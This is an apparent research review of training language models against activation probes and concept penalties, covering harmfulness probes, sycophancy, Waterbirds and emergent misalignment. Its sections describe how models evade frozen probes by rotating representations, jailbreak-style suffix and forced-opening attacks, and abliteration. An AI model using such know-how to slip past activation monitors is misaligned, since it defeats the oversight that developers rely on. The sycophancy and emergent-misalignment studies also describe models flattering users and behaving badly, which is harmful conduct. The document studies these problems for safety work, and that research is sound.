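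Lighter pressure seems to do less damage to the ranking. The frozen toxicity probe that Wehner and Fritz trained against ended with an AUROC of 0.942, against 0.974 in a model trained without the penalty. They attribute most of the lost accuracy to a general fall in scores that a lower threshold would correct. (They ran each setting once.)

By the end of training, the continued and restarted probe directions had rotated by up to about 90 degrees. Chance may explain some of this rotation, because the ten probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted to different samples from one unchanged model had an average cosine of only 0.25, or about 76 degrees. Chance explains less of a continued probe's movement, since it sees the same texts every time and starts from its previous weights. Using the difference of means, a steadier measure, Fel and colleagues found rotations of up to 62 degrees on Mistral and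 58 on Llama. The representation therefore did rotate, though probably by less than the probes did.

Part of this movement is drift that occurs even without a probe in the loss. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that, in the runs that weakened refusal, the frozen probe kept 38% of its original separation at the last token before the model's answer, while a refitted probe kept 67%. Re-estimating the probe during training corrects for both this drift and the movement caused by the probe loss, so comparing frozen and re-estimated probes cannot separate the two effects.

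Refitted linear probes could still detect harmfulness after training in all three regimes. Their AUROC was 0.87 to 0.90 in the single-probe runs, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the starting models. In one case the retrained Llama answered a question about bombs with a dessert recipe, and a refitted probe scored the word "bomb" highest.

### Answers without refusals

At the selected checkpoints from continued runs, a mixture of other outputs had replaced harmful compliance, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers to harmful prompts. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers filtered out obviously broken text with simple rules and had GPT-5-mini sort the rest into categories.

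Some replies changed the meaning of the request. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others only looked like compliance. For example, a script to hijack computers for mining cryptocurrency had plausible variable names and calls but would not do the job. Some drifted off topic, such as a reply about counterfeit money that turned into musings on rivers and mountains. A large share, especially on Mistral, was disrupted text. For example, one strategy for posting fake Amazon reviews was a list of numbers that ran past 60 with no text beside them.

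The workshop version called its results "natural refusals", and its abstract mentions only the reinterpretations and the cheerful changes of subject. That label is more favourable than the later counts justify. A low StrongREJECT score shows that a response gives a malicious user little help, but that response could be a page of numbers rather than a polite refusal.

The probe loss allows all of these outcomes because it does not specify what a good answer is. Any text satisfies it if the tokens score below −1, and the KL anchor does not cover answers to harmful prompts. The researchers had also chosen starting models with little refusal behaviour, so the models had few existing refusals to revert to. The loss contains only the activation term, so a training step does not compare a refusal with a garbled answer and make the refusal more likely.

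More training makes the text worse. In the rerun by Fel and colleagues, the Mistral model answered a request for a defamatory article with a string of commas and single letters after 1,000 updates against a re-estimated probe.

The honesty runs did not degrade in this way. The trained Qwen models stayed on the subject and challenged false premises. This may be because the model already gives the true answer when asked plainly, so a good answer was easy to reach, although the layers, anchor and model also differed.

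### One probe or several

A single direction might miss some kinds of harm, so the researchers also trained against several probes at once, an idea they took from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025). Each probe z_k = w_k·h + b_k defines a flat boundary in activation space, and the detector raises a flag if any score is above zero. The safe region, where no score is above zero, is a flat-sided shape called a polytope, and its sides are called facets.

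The fitting procedure requires a benign token to lie on the safe side of every facet, but it assigns each harmful token to a single facet and only requires the token to lie on the unsafe side of that one. This allows facets to specialise. Chen and colleagues gave their probes no labels for types of harm, yet one facet responded most to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. During fine-tuning, the loss sums the hinge penalties of all K facets for each answer token.

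The second variation is a nonlinear detector. It passes the activation through a learned layer, φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e), where ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and then applies one or more linear scores to the result. The detector's boundary is therefore curved in the original space. When the researchers kept updating a nonlinear polytope during training, they refitted the facets and left E unchanged.

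Using more probes did not make the frozen regime more robust. With a frozen nonlinear polytope of 16 facets, ClearHarm scores were 0.67 on Mistral and 0.63 on Llama, slightly worse than with one frozen linear probe. In the linear case, if 16 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are linearly independent, some shift always lowers all 16 scores by the same amount. The model can evade a fixed polytope much as it evades a single probe.

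With continued probes, the nonlinear polytope did better than the single linear probe, with 0.01 against 0.06 on Mistral and 0.05 against 0.22 on Llama. The Llama difference was as large in the second evaluation (0.13 against 0.35). It could still be due to luck in training, because the four combinations (linear or nonlinear, single or multiple probes) gave overlapping trade-offs between harmfulness and utility across whole runs. The polytope also detected harmfulness no better than the linear probe at the start.

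The number of facets mattered even less. On Mistral, the Zurich and Tübingen researchers tried 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 facets, and only 64 did slightly better than the rest. Similarly, Wehner and Fritz had found that supervised fine-tuning with frozen toxicity probes ended with 35% toxic answers whether it used one probe or ten.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, gained a good deal from adding facets. They used the polytope to correct a model's activations as it generated text, without changing its weights. On Llama 2, the attack success rate fell below 0.1% with 20 facets, and two other models kept improving up to about 30 facets. Many facets still stayed inactive. The results plausibly differ because a fixed polytope has to cover every kind of harm at once. A single re-estimated probe takes up to 50 different directions over a run, so it can cover in sequence some of what many facets cover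 together.

### Comparison with other methods

To compare fairly with DPO, the researchers selected prompts for which BeaverTails contains both a harmful and a benign completion. DPO treated the benign completion as preferred, and the probes were trained on the same pairs. On Mistral, training against continued probes gave a better trade-off than DPO with 500, 750 or 1,000 pairs, and DPO matched it only with 5,000. Training against continued probes also outperformed two methods that adjust activations during generation without changing the weights, including the polytope correction by Chen and colleagues.

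Probe training and DPO used the same number of labelled pairs, but their other training data differed. Probe training also used separate prompts, answers that the model wrote itself, and 1,000 ordinary exchanges for the anchor, whereas DPO learned from stored completions. To strengthen DPO, Fel and colleagues built pairs from the starting model's own answers. This version of DPO brought Mistral's JailbreakBench score to 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the re-estimated probe. When they forced the answer to begin compliantly, the scores were 0.55 for DPO and 0.21 for the probe.

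That forced opening is one of two attacks in the original paper. The other searches for a nonsensical 30-token suffix to the prompt that makes the model likely to start complying. The scores on ClearHarm were:

| Model | Mistral: suffix | Mistral: forced opening | Llama: suffix | Llama: forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
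| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| One continued linear probe | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Continued nonlinear polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct before abliteration | – | – | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The forced opening is the more informative test, because the suffix made both starting models less harmful than a plain request did, presumably because they already complied and the extra tokens only confused them. Against the forced opening, probe training clearly did better than DPO and Llama's own safety training. Probe training penalises every answer token, while ordinary refusal training often has most of its effect on the first few words. Neither attack was designed to counter the probe training, so the results do not show how the models would fare against an attacker who knew about it.

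Abliteration raised the standard Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of the continued-probe checkpoints by no more than 0.07. Three of the four restarted-probe checkpoints rose by about 0.2. This resistance is limited evidence of robustness, because the tool looks for refusal directions and keeps the version of the model that refuses least, and the probe-trained models hardly refused to begin with.

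Ordinary fine-tuning completely undid the improvement. The researchers trained four of the re-estimated Llama checkpoints for 75 steps on 400 harmless conversations. The continued polytope's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and the restarted linear probe's from 0.08 to 0.91, while the standard Llama's rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe-trained models are still the abliterated model with a small correction on top, which further training easily overwrites. A developer who used this method would have to apply it last, or repeat it after every later round of fine-tuning.

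## Penalising the use of a concept instead of its presence

A penalty on a probe's score discourages any activation that contains the concept, which is often more than the developer wants. A model that screens job applications can represent an applicant's gender without harm, provided the gender doesn't affect its scores, and a chatbot has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it. Fel and colleagues also tried penalising reliance, their term for how strongly a model's output depends on a concept. A model can satisfy this penalty while the original probe still detects the concept accurately. Whether the probe keeps working in practice depends on the form of the penalty and on the layer.

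Text alone is not enough to measure how much a model relies on a concept. A second model that reads a résumé can detect a mention of gender, but not whether the first model's score would change if the gender were different. The penalty therefore has to use the internals of the model being trained, with gradients flowing through them.

### Measuring dependence

A model can be split at some layer into a lower part, which turns the input into an activation h, and an upper part, the readout, which turns h into a single number s(h). This number could be a classifier's score for one class or, in DPO, the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one.

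Now let v be a direction of length 1 along which activations change with the concept. If h moves a tiny distance along v, the output changes at the rate ∇s(h)·v. The Gradient penalty squares this slope, so that positive and negative responses both count, and averages it over examples:

loss = task loss + λ · E[ (∇s(h)·v)² ]

Because the penalty contains a derivative, computing its gradient takes a second backward pass through the readout. An earlier form of the idea appears in *From Hope to Safety* (2023), which corrected already trained networks by penalising their sensitivity along the direction of a bias concept.

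Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by the amount of the concept in the activation:

E[ (∇s(h)·v)² · (h·v)² ]

Gradient × Input is closer to what people usually mean by a contribution, because a steep response to something that never occurs has no effect on the output. But training can reduce this penalty in two ways. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the activation's coordinate along v is 2. The Gradient penalty is then 0.5² = 0.25, and the Gradient × Input penalty is (0.5 × 2)² = 1. For a fixed v, training can reduce the Gradient penalty only by flattening the slope. It can bring the Gradient × Input penalty to zero either by flattening the slope or by leaving the slope at 0.5 and moving the coordinate to zero for every input. In the second case, the lower layers have erased the concept along v, so a probe that reads along v can no longer detect it.

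The difference disappears if the lower layers are frozen. For a linear readout, s(h) = r·h + c, the slope along v is r·v everywhere, and Fel and colleagues prove that all seven penalties they tried equal (r·v)² times a positive constant. The penalties therefore all lead to the same solutions, as long as some readout can do the task perfectly well without the concept. For Gradient × Input, the constant is the average of (h·v)², which is fixed only while the activations don't change. If the lower layers are trained too, training can also lower the penalty by shrinking this average.

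### A good detector can be a poor target

The penalty's effectiveness depends on how closely v matches the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. The weight vector of a trained probe, the obvious choice for v, can differ from this direction because it is tuned to separate two classes.

A two-dimensional example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the average activation is (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, so the difference of means is (2, 0) and points along the first axis. In both classes each coordinate has noise with variance 1, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.8. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but it carries much of the noise that blurs the first, so a good detector subtracts it. The best linear detector multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the noise covariance Σ:

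Σ⁻¹ (2, 0) ∝ (1, −0.8)

The direction of h₁ − 0.8h₂ is 39 degrees away from the difference of means, and it is clearly the better monitor. Along the first axis, the class means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so with Gaussian noise a threshold halfway between them classifies 84% of examples correctly. The score h₁ − 0.8h₂ also puts the means 2 apart, but its standard deviation is only 0.6, which raises the accuracy to 95%.

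The detector's direction fails as the target of a penalty because a model can depend on the concept without being penalised. For example, the readout s(h) = 0.8h₁ + h₂ has weights perpendicular to the detector's direction, (1, −0.8), so the gradient penalty along that direction is zero. Yet switching the concept on moves the activation by (2, 0) and raises the output by 1.6. The penalty along the difference of means is 0.8² = 0.64 for the same readout, and it falls only if the readout puts less weight on the first coordinate.

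This makes the difference of means the natural choice, provided that the examples used to compute it vary the concept and keep everything else balanced. If every waterbird in the examples stood in front of water, the difference would mix bird and background, and the penalty would discourage the model from recognising birds.

Fel and colleagues tested the choice of direction on Waterbirds, an image task described below, with the lower layers frozen and the same penalty strength for each direction. With Gradient × Input, worst-group accuracy was about 90% along the difference of means and about 80% along the direction of a logistic probe fitted on the same balanced images. They then tried a family of directions that trade off predicting the concept against capturing variance in the activations. The direction chosen purely for prediction did worst, at 61% to 63%. Accuracy rose as the weight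 on variance increased, stayed flat over a range that includes the difference of means, and fell once variance dominated. So the difference of means is one of several good choices, and its main advantage is needing no tuning.

The poor result for pure prediction is consistent with the two-dimensional example. The most reliable detector often reads a coordinate where the activations hardly vary within either class. A readout gains little from such a coordinate, and penalising it leaves the coordinates with more variation unpenalised.

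### Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, a model classifies pictures of birds as landbirds or waterbirds, each shown against a land or water background. Fel and colleagues built a version with 2,066 training images in which the background always matches the bird type, so a model can get a perfect training score by using either the bird or the background. The test set shows each of 256 new birds on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background, so it is low for a model that relies on the background.

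The image encoder was DINOv2, a pretrained vision model from Meta, with a small readout on top. The background direction was a difference of means computed from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without labels for bird type. When the encoder was trainable, this direction was recomputed every 100 steps, because an encoder can otherwise learn to represent the background along another direction. The original probe kept the first direction throughout.

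With a trainable encoder and the penalty at its last layer, all the penalties worked. Worst-group accuracy was between 93% and 97.7%, against 51.6% for training without a penalty. They split on what happened to the original probe. Three kept its AUROC near 1:

- Gradient
- SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over noisy copies of the activation
- Noise, which compares the output before and after a random step along v

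The most accurate penalties pushed the linear probe's accuracy towards chance. With the Gradient × Input penalty, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each type of bird. A refitted nonlinear probe also failed, which suggests that the last layer no longer held any information about the background.

Fel and colleagues checked that the factor h·v was responsible by scaling down the gradient that flows through it. When the scale was below a critical value, the background stayed as readable as it was without a penalty. Above that value, training switched abruptly to erasing the background, and it switched sooner under stronger penalties. Detaching h·v therefore prevents training from satisfying the penalty by erasing the concept.

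The layer mattered too. With the penalty at block 9, in the middle of the encoder, the original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 1 under every penalty, even Gradient × Input. Accuracy was lower there, ranging from 85.9% for Gradient × Input to 93.8% for Shuffle, which swaps the concept coordinate between examples. Methods that project the background out of the activations stopped the original probe from detecting it at both layers, though at block 9 a nonlinear probe still could.

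These results are strong for training data without counterexamples, but the method also used images of 64 birds on both backgrounds, which supply the counterexamples that the training set lacks. These images have no bird labels, so they are easier to obtain than ordinary counterexamples. A developer still has to know about the shortcut and be able to produce matched pairs.

A second experiment was an attempt to relax that requirement. Chest drains are a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so a classifier can learn to spot the drain instead of the disease. When trained on 1,152 X-rays in which drain and disease always coincided, an unpenalised readout had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, against 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. A language model then picked out internal encoder features that seemed unrelated to the disease. In several cases, readouts penalised along the resulting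 directions matched or exceeded the accuracy of the one trained on balanced data. The language model was given no drain labels, but it ranked images from a pool that the researchers had balanced using those labels, so the procedure was not fully automatic. The test set has only 25 patients per group, which gives each group's accuracy a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

### Sycophancy with no sycophantic examples

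Waterbirds is a toy problem in which the unwanted feature is obvious. The language-model experiment addresses a harder case, in which nobody can find the unwanted behaviour in the training data.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced the problem in OLMo 3, a family of open language models with public training data. They asked a model multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, told it that it was wrong, and counted how often it gave in. The 7-billion-parameter model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Yet only 4% of the preference data was multi-turn conversations, and none of it showed a model giving in to a false correction.

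The cause was how the answers were paired. In the part of the data with the largest effect, a large model had written every preferred answer and a small model every rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. DPO trains a model on the difference between preferred and rejected answers, which here included the tendency to give in. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

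Fel and colleagues trained on the same kind of data and penalised the dependence of the DPO margin on a sycophancy direction. This direction was the difference of means between replies in which the model gave in and replies in which it held firm. With Gradient × Input, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept DPO's usual gains on six benchmarks. The method worked with either a fixed or a re-estimated direction, and it also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

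Most of the alternatives failed. Filtering the data, subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward, and prompting the model to be sycophantic during training all lost about as much of DPO's benefit as a lower learning rate would for the same reduction in sycophancy. Shuffle and Noise, which had done well on birds, also did poorly. Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods need some visible sycophancy in the examples. That is plausible for filtering and the reward penalty, which score one answer at a time and detect no sycophancy. It explains less well why Shuffle and Noise, two other penalties on dependence, failed.

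A fixed direction worked in the sycophancy experiment, whereas frozen harmfulness probes clearly failed, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute this to penalising use instead of presence. The sycophancy runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the preference data contained plenty for the model to learn besides sycophancy.

The original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931, over a run of 975 steps, while a refitted linear probe separated the classes perfectly throughout. That run re-estimated the penalty direction every ten steps, so the figures do not show how well the original direction would detect sycophancy under a fixed penalty. The test was also easy, because the replies came from ten templates with openings such as "I stand by my answer", and the probes were applied to exactly those opening words.

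Fel and colleagues replaced some layers of the ordinary DPO model with those of the penalised model. Replacing five consecutive layers ending around layer 17, where the penalty was applied, recovered about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, while replacing single layers above it recovered none. The penalty therefore seems to have changed what the lower layers pass on, rather than mainly teaching the upper layers to ignore sycophancy. Gradient × Input had the same effect on Waterbirds, though here most of the information stayed readable.

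### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering also uses a set direction but adds no penalty. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The developer computes a difference of means between answers that show an unwanted trait and answers that show its opposite, then adds that vector to the activations during fine-tuning:

h → h + εv

During training, the developer adds v, the vector for the unwanted trait, to the activations at every token of one layer, with a strength ε. The developer removes the vector after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding the vector means the model no longer has to shift along v to fit the data.

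Suppose fitting the data requires 3 more units of the trait. If the steering vector supplies 2, the weights need to supply only 1. If the vector supplies 5, training pushes the weights 2 units the other way, and the model shows less of the trait than before once the vector is removed. Fel and colleagues point out that, in a linear readout with a bias term, a constant shift changes only the bias. In that simple case, preventative steering changes how much of the trait the model shows by default but not how strongly the output depends on it, so it would not stop a classifier from relying on the background.

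The method often works for character traits, where the default level is usually what matters. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers full of malicious advice. A judge model then scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 with ordinary fine-tuning, 33.3 with steering at strength 2, and 2.8 at strength 9. Steering with a random vector of the same length barely helped. The method could also reduce a trait that the model already had, as expected from the arithmetic.

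A common account is that the vector "explains away" the trait in the data, leaving less for the weights to learn. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to steering, prompting, filtering and reward penalties. If this fully explained the protection, adding the vector should make the training text easier to predict. Grant and colleagues found this only at low strengths. At strength 2, the vector raised the loss on the text from 3.70 to 3.97, yet the protection kept improving as the strength grew. At such strengths, the vector supplies more of the trait than is needed to fit the data, and training adjusts the weights to counteract the excess.

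That push can also stop a model from learning harmless habits. When the malicious answers were also written in capitals, an unprotected model learned to write 99.4% of its letters that way, and a model steered at strength 2 only 50.8%. Stronger steering blocked the harmless habit along with the harmful one. Protection also varied between traits and models. On Qwen3-4B, steering reduced the score for talking like a pirate from 95.2 to 2.5, but the score for hallucination only from 99.2 to 98.5. The hallucination training data were not pushing activations along v, so the vector had no push to replace. A developer can check for this before training, but on another model protection was weak even though the check looked favourable.

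In the OLMo experiment, preventative steering along the sycophancy direction was the best of the alternatives, somewhat behind Gradient × Input.

### Removing the concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), does the reverse. At each forward pass during fine-tuning, it deletes the concept's coordinate from the activations:

h → h − (h·v)v

Ablation keeps the concept along v from reaching the later layers, so the task loss can neither strengthen nor weaken their reliance on it. Fel and colleagues note that, for a linear readout, the weight along v gets no gradient and keeps its initial value. If the model already relied on the concept before fine-tuning, it will do so again once the developer removes the ablation. A penalty on dependence, by contrast, drives that weight towards zero. Ablation is therefore better suited to preventing fine-tuning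 from introducing a trait than to removing one the model already has.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) is a close test of the idea. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice to behave badly on unrelated questions too. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses after two system prompts, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and took the main directions in which the activations differed. Deleting these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting random directions had no effect.

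Unfortunately, ablation also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Losing it did no harm in this case, because the behaviour was giving bad advice, but the result cannot show that ablation stops a behaviour from generalising while still letting the model learn it. The result also comes from a single model.

Removing a direction from the gradient does not have the same effect as removing it from the activations. Nadaf applied the same projection to the weight gradient and left misalignment unchanged, at 26.6% against 26.7%. Grant and colleagues removed the component of the activation gradient along the evil direction, which lowered the score only from 90.0 to 89.6. Reversing that component lowered it to 0.5. Presumably the model can still learn the trait through other directions when only one is removed from the gradient.

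Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, blocked misalignment more selectively. They looked for internal features that could both induce misalignment in a healthy model and repair it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning they then penalised only increases in these features over the starting model's values on the same text:

max(0, z_θ − z_base)²

The sign is reversed for features that fall as misalignment grows. This method penalises the concept's presence, but does not penalise it at its usual level. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better trade-off than preventative steering gave in the same setting. But the misalignment came back with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through features and layers that the penalty did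 not cover.

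## Why a concept returns along a new direction, and how often to re-estimate

Fel and colleagues kept recomputing the background direction on Waterbirds so that the encoder could not avoid the penalty by moving the background to a new direction. They explain this re-encoding with a small linear model. As long as the concept would still reduce the task loss, ordinary gradient descent re-encodes it along a direction that the later layers already read, starting at the first step. Re-estimating the direction helps only if it is done often enough to outpace this regrowth.

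### A two-layer linear model

The input x consists of several core features, which the developer wants the network to use, and one unwanted concept with value u. The concept has variance 1 and, in the simplest case, is independent of the core features. An encoder W turns the input into a hidden activation Wx. Each column of W is the vector by which one input feature moves that activation. A projection P then deletes the activation's coordinate along a direction v, and the output weights w turn what remains into a prediction. (In this section w stands for these output weights, not for a probe direction.)

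ŷ = w · P W x

Fel and colleagues first train the network without P until it predicts as well as any linear model can. At that point the concept's column, W_u, lies along v. They then insert P, keep it fixed, and continue to train W and w.

To see what gradient descent does next, add a small vector d to W_u. The activation changes by u·d and the prediction by u(Pw · d). With the squared loss ½e², where e = ŷ − y is the error, the average loss changes by E[e·u] (Pw · d). A gradient step of size η therefore changes the concept's column by

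ΔW_u = −η · E[e·u] · Pw

Pw is the part of the output weights that remains after the projection. It can't be zero in a useful network, because the output depends on the core features through it. It also has no component along v, so no update changes the part of W_u that lies along v. The old encoding therefore stays fixed, and any new encoding has to form in the remaining directions.

E[e·u] is the average product of the error and the concept. Before the projection it is zero, since a fully trained linear model has no error left that u could help to predict. Removing the concept takes a term βu out of the prediction, where β is the weight that the best linear predictor gives to u. The error now contains −βu, so E[e·u] = −β and the column grows by ηβPw at the first step. The concept's contribution to the output, Pw · W_u, grows by

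η · |Pw|² · β

Neither factor in the update contains W_u, so the growth rate doesn't depend on how much of the concept is left. Exact deletion therefore neither stops regrowth nor delays it for long, and a more accurate v hardly helps. When Fel and colleagues tilted the deleted direction away from the true one, some of the concept remained and regrowth started from a higher level, but its speed barely changed.

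Suppose |Pw| = 2, β = 0.5 and η = 0.01. The first step restores 0.01 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.02 of the concept's contribution, whose old size was 0.5. Later steps restore less because the error shrinks as the concept returns. If Pw stays the same, each step closes 4% of the remaining gap. After 25 steps, which would have restored the whole contribution at the initial rate, about 64% has returned, and after 75 steps about 95%. These percentages don't depend on β, because a more useful concept (one with a larger β) grows back faster but also has more to regain.

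In a simulation of the model, the correlation between the concept and the activation coordinate used to compute the output rose from 0.02 just after the projection to 0.61 at the end. It reached 0.32 after a fortieth of the simulated time. It did not approach 1, presumably because the same coordinate also carries core features.

### Residual networks

In a transformer, let the projection act on the residual stream after block j, and let w now be the gradient of the prediction with respect to the projected stream, treated as constant for a small change. A change in the output of any earlier block reaches the projection unaltered through the running sum, along with whatever the blocks in between make of it. If block i ends in a matrix W_i that multiplies some inner activations g_i, the direct route contributes

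ΔW_i = −η · Pw · E[e·g_i]ᵀ

This is the same update with g_i in place of the input. Just after the deletion, E[e·g_i] is roughly −β times the covariance between g_i and the concept. If a block below the projection has inner activations that carry the concept, the gradient therefore pushes that block to write the concept along Pw.

Only the component along v of block j's final matrix stays frozen, which is far less than in the two-layer case. Deleting a direction at one layer also blocks only one of the routes by which the model can use the concept. Earlier blocks can still write the concept along v for later blocks to use before the projection, and blocks above the projection can write it there again because they add their outputs to the full stream. In a language model, attention can also copy the concept from another token's position.

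Fel and colleagues see support for this in their sycophancy experiment, where most of the penalty's effect was in the few layers up to the one it acted on. This fits the derivation, but many other accounts of training would also predict changes below the layer where a loss applies.

### Drift on Waterbirds

The direction representing the background in the Waterbirds encoder moved much as the linear model predicts. Without a penalty, the difference of means between land and water backgrounds hardly changed direction during training. With a penalty along the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the current difference of means moved away from that direction. The readout became insensitive to the background along the old direction, while the encoder represented the background along a new one.

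To find out how often the direction needs refreshing, Fel and colleagues recomputed it every 50, 500 or 5,000 steps under the Gradient × Input penalty at the last layer. They used ten seeds per setting and followed each run for five refresh periods. At every step they measured how much the background, along its current direction, contributed to the output.

Each refresh sharply reduced this contribution. With refreshes every 50 steps, it had little time to grow back and fell from one period to the next. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. With refreshes every 5,000 steps, the contribution grew back between refreshes. Accuracy also went longer without improving and dipped further just after each refresh.

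The rise from 85% to 95% is between two points in the same runs, so part of it may be ordinary training progress. The regrowth is better evidence, because it recurs in the longer periods and each refresh reverses it. The runs also differed in length (250 steps versus 25,000), so the sweep does not compare final accuracy after equal amounts of training.

### Choosing the refresh period

The linear model turns "often enough" into a number. If Pw stays fixed, the share of its old contribution that the concept regains K steps after a refresh is

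1 − (1 − η|Pw|²)^K

In the worked example, this is 18% after 5 steps, 64% after 25 and 98% after 100. The refresh period therefore has to be well below 1/(η|Pw|²), which is 25 steps here. A developer who refreshed every 100 steps would spend most of that time penalising a direction that the network had largely stopped depending on.

How quickly a concept returns along a new direction depends on the learning rate, on how strongly the later layers read the remaining directions, and, in absolute terms, on how much the concept could still reduce the task loss. Re-estimating and removing the direction raises the task loss again, which renews the pressure to re-encode the concept. This pressure fades only if the network learns to do the task without the concept, or if the concept was never very useful.

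The learning rate alone is a poor guide. The Waterbirds encoder and the sycophancy run both used a rate of 10⁻⁶, yet after 50 steps the sycophancy direction had turned by less than half a degree. Part of the reason is that the rate was still warming up to its full value at that point. But even at the end of the 975 steps, the new component was smaller than the part along the original direction, which puts the total rotation below 45 degrees. This slow movement may be why a fixed direction worked about as well as a re-estimated one against sycophancy. (These measurements come from the run with a re-estimated direction, which averaged each new estimate with the previous one. This smooths out noise but makes the penalty lag slightly.)

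A developer can measure how fast a concept's direction changes by recomputing it on a fixed set of labelled examples and checking how far it has turned and how much the output depends on it. This takes little compute with a difference of means. On Waterbirds, each estimate needed one pass over 128 images. Re-estimating a probe also requires an optimisation run each time, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* did this for its harmfulness probes after every model update.

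This trade-off came up in work on image models before it did in work on language models. In *Concept Distillation*, Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023) fine-tuned image models with a penalty on concept sensitivity, using an algorithm that lets the user set how often to recalculate the concept direction. They first used a significance test to discard unreliable directions, but it was too slow when the directions changed often, so they instead required the classifier behind each direction to be more than 70% accurate.

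*From Hope to Safety* avoids re-estimating the direction by freezing every layer up to the one with the penalty. The activations at that layer then cannot change, so the direction stays valid for the whole run. In the main frozen-encoder runs by Fel and colleagues, all seven dependence penalties brought worst-group accuracy above 94%, and the original probe kept its initial accuracy. Freezing is the simplest solution when training only the upper layers is enough to learn the task. It is less suitable when the useful changes have to happen in lower layers, as they apparently did in the sycophancy experiment.

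### When the new direction overlaps with useful features

The new encoding grows along Pw, the direction along which the output already reads the core features that the task needs. The concept now shares a direction with those features instead of having its own, so deleting it again can reduce task performance.

Suppose a hidden space has two coordinates. The core feature moves the activation by (1, 0), the concept moves it by (0, 1), and the output weights are (2, 0.5). Deleting the second coordinate leaves effective output weights of Pw = (2, 0), as in the worked example. The concept regains its old contribution of 0.5 when its vector reaches (0.25, 1). A developer who re-estimates the direction now finds (0.25, 1) and deletes that instead. This also changes the core feature's vector from (1, 0) to about (0.94, −0.24) and reduces its contribution to the output from 2 to 1.76.

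That loss is small, but it grows with the concept's usefulness. With output weights of (2, 2), the concept's column grows to (1, 1). Deleting that direction turns the core feature's vector into (0.5, −0.5), so its contribution to the output becomes 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The core feature is still present in the activation, but it has no effect on the output until further training adjusts the weights.

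Fel and colleagues observed this damage in a small residual network with a fixed projection and a task with two possible answers. When they deleted the concept's current direction at points in the first 1,000 steps after the projection, accuracy fell to between 0.42 and 0.56, below the 0.608 that a model that never used the concept could have reached. The same deletion did less damage in the last 2,000 of the 6,000 steps, leaving accuracy at 0.57 to 0.60, because the concept and the core features slowly separate as the output weights continue to change.

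Waiting longer between refreshes can therefore make each one less harmful, but the network uses the concept in the meantime. Very frequent refreshes change the direction only slightly each time, but the losses can add up. When the small network had a purely linear output and a new projection every 20 steps, accuracy fell to chance after about 600 steps. A moderate penalty does less harm than a deletion because the output can still use some of the information it reads. The dips after late refreshes on Waterbirds were temporary.

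The overlap also appears in trained image models, though not always. Fel and colleagues tested LEACE, which makes the average activation the same for both backgrounds while changing activations as little as possible, and refitted it at every training step. The cosine between the background direction and the direction separating the two bird types rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2, and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50, an older image network. With Gradient × Input, the cosine in DINOv2 peaked at 0.36 and then fell to nearly zero. In the sycophancy run, the new component of the direction stayed almost perpendicular to the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, with a cosine below 0.043, so re-estimating the direction was less likely to harm the preference task.

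### Limits of the linear model

The linear model always returns to its original reliance on the concept when trained to convergence, because only the concept can fully replace what the projection removed. If the core features correlate with the concept, they can partly replace what was removed, and the recovery has two phases. Training first puts weight on both the concept and the correlated core features, then slowly moves the weight from those features back to the concept.

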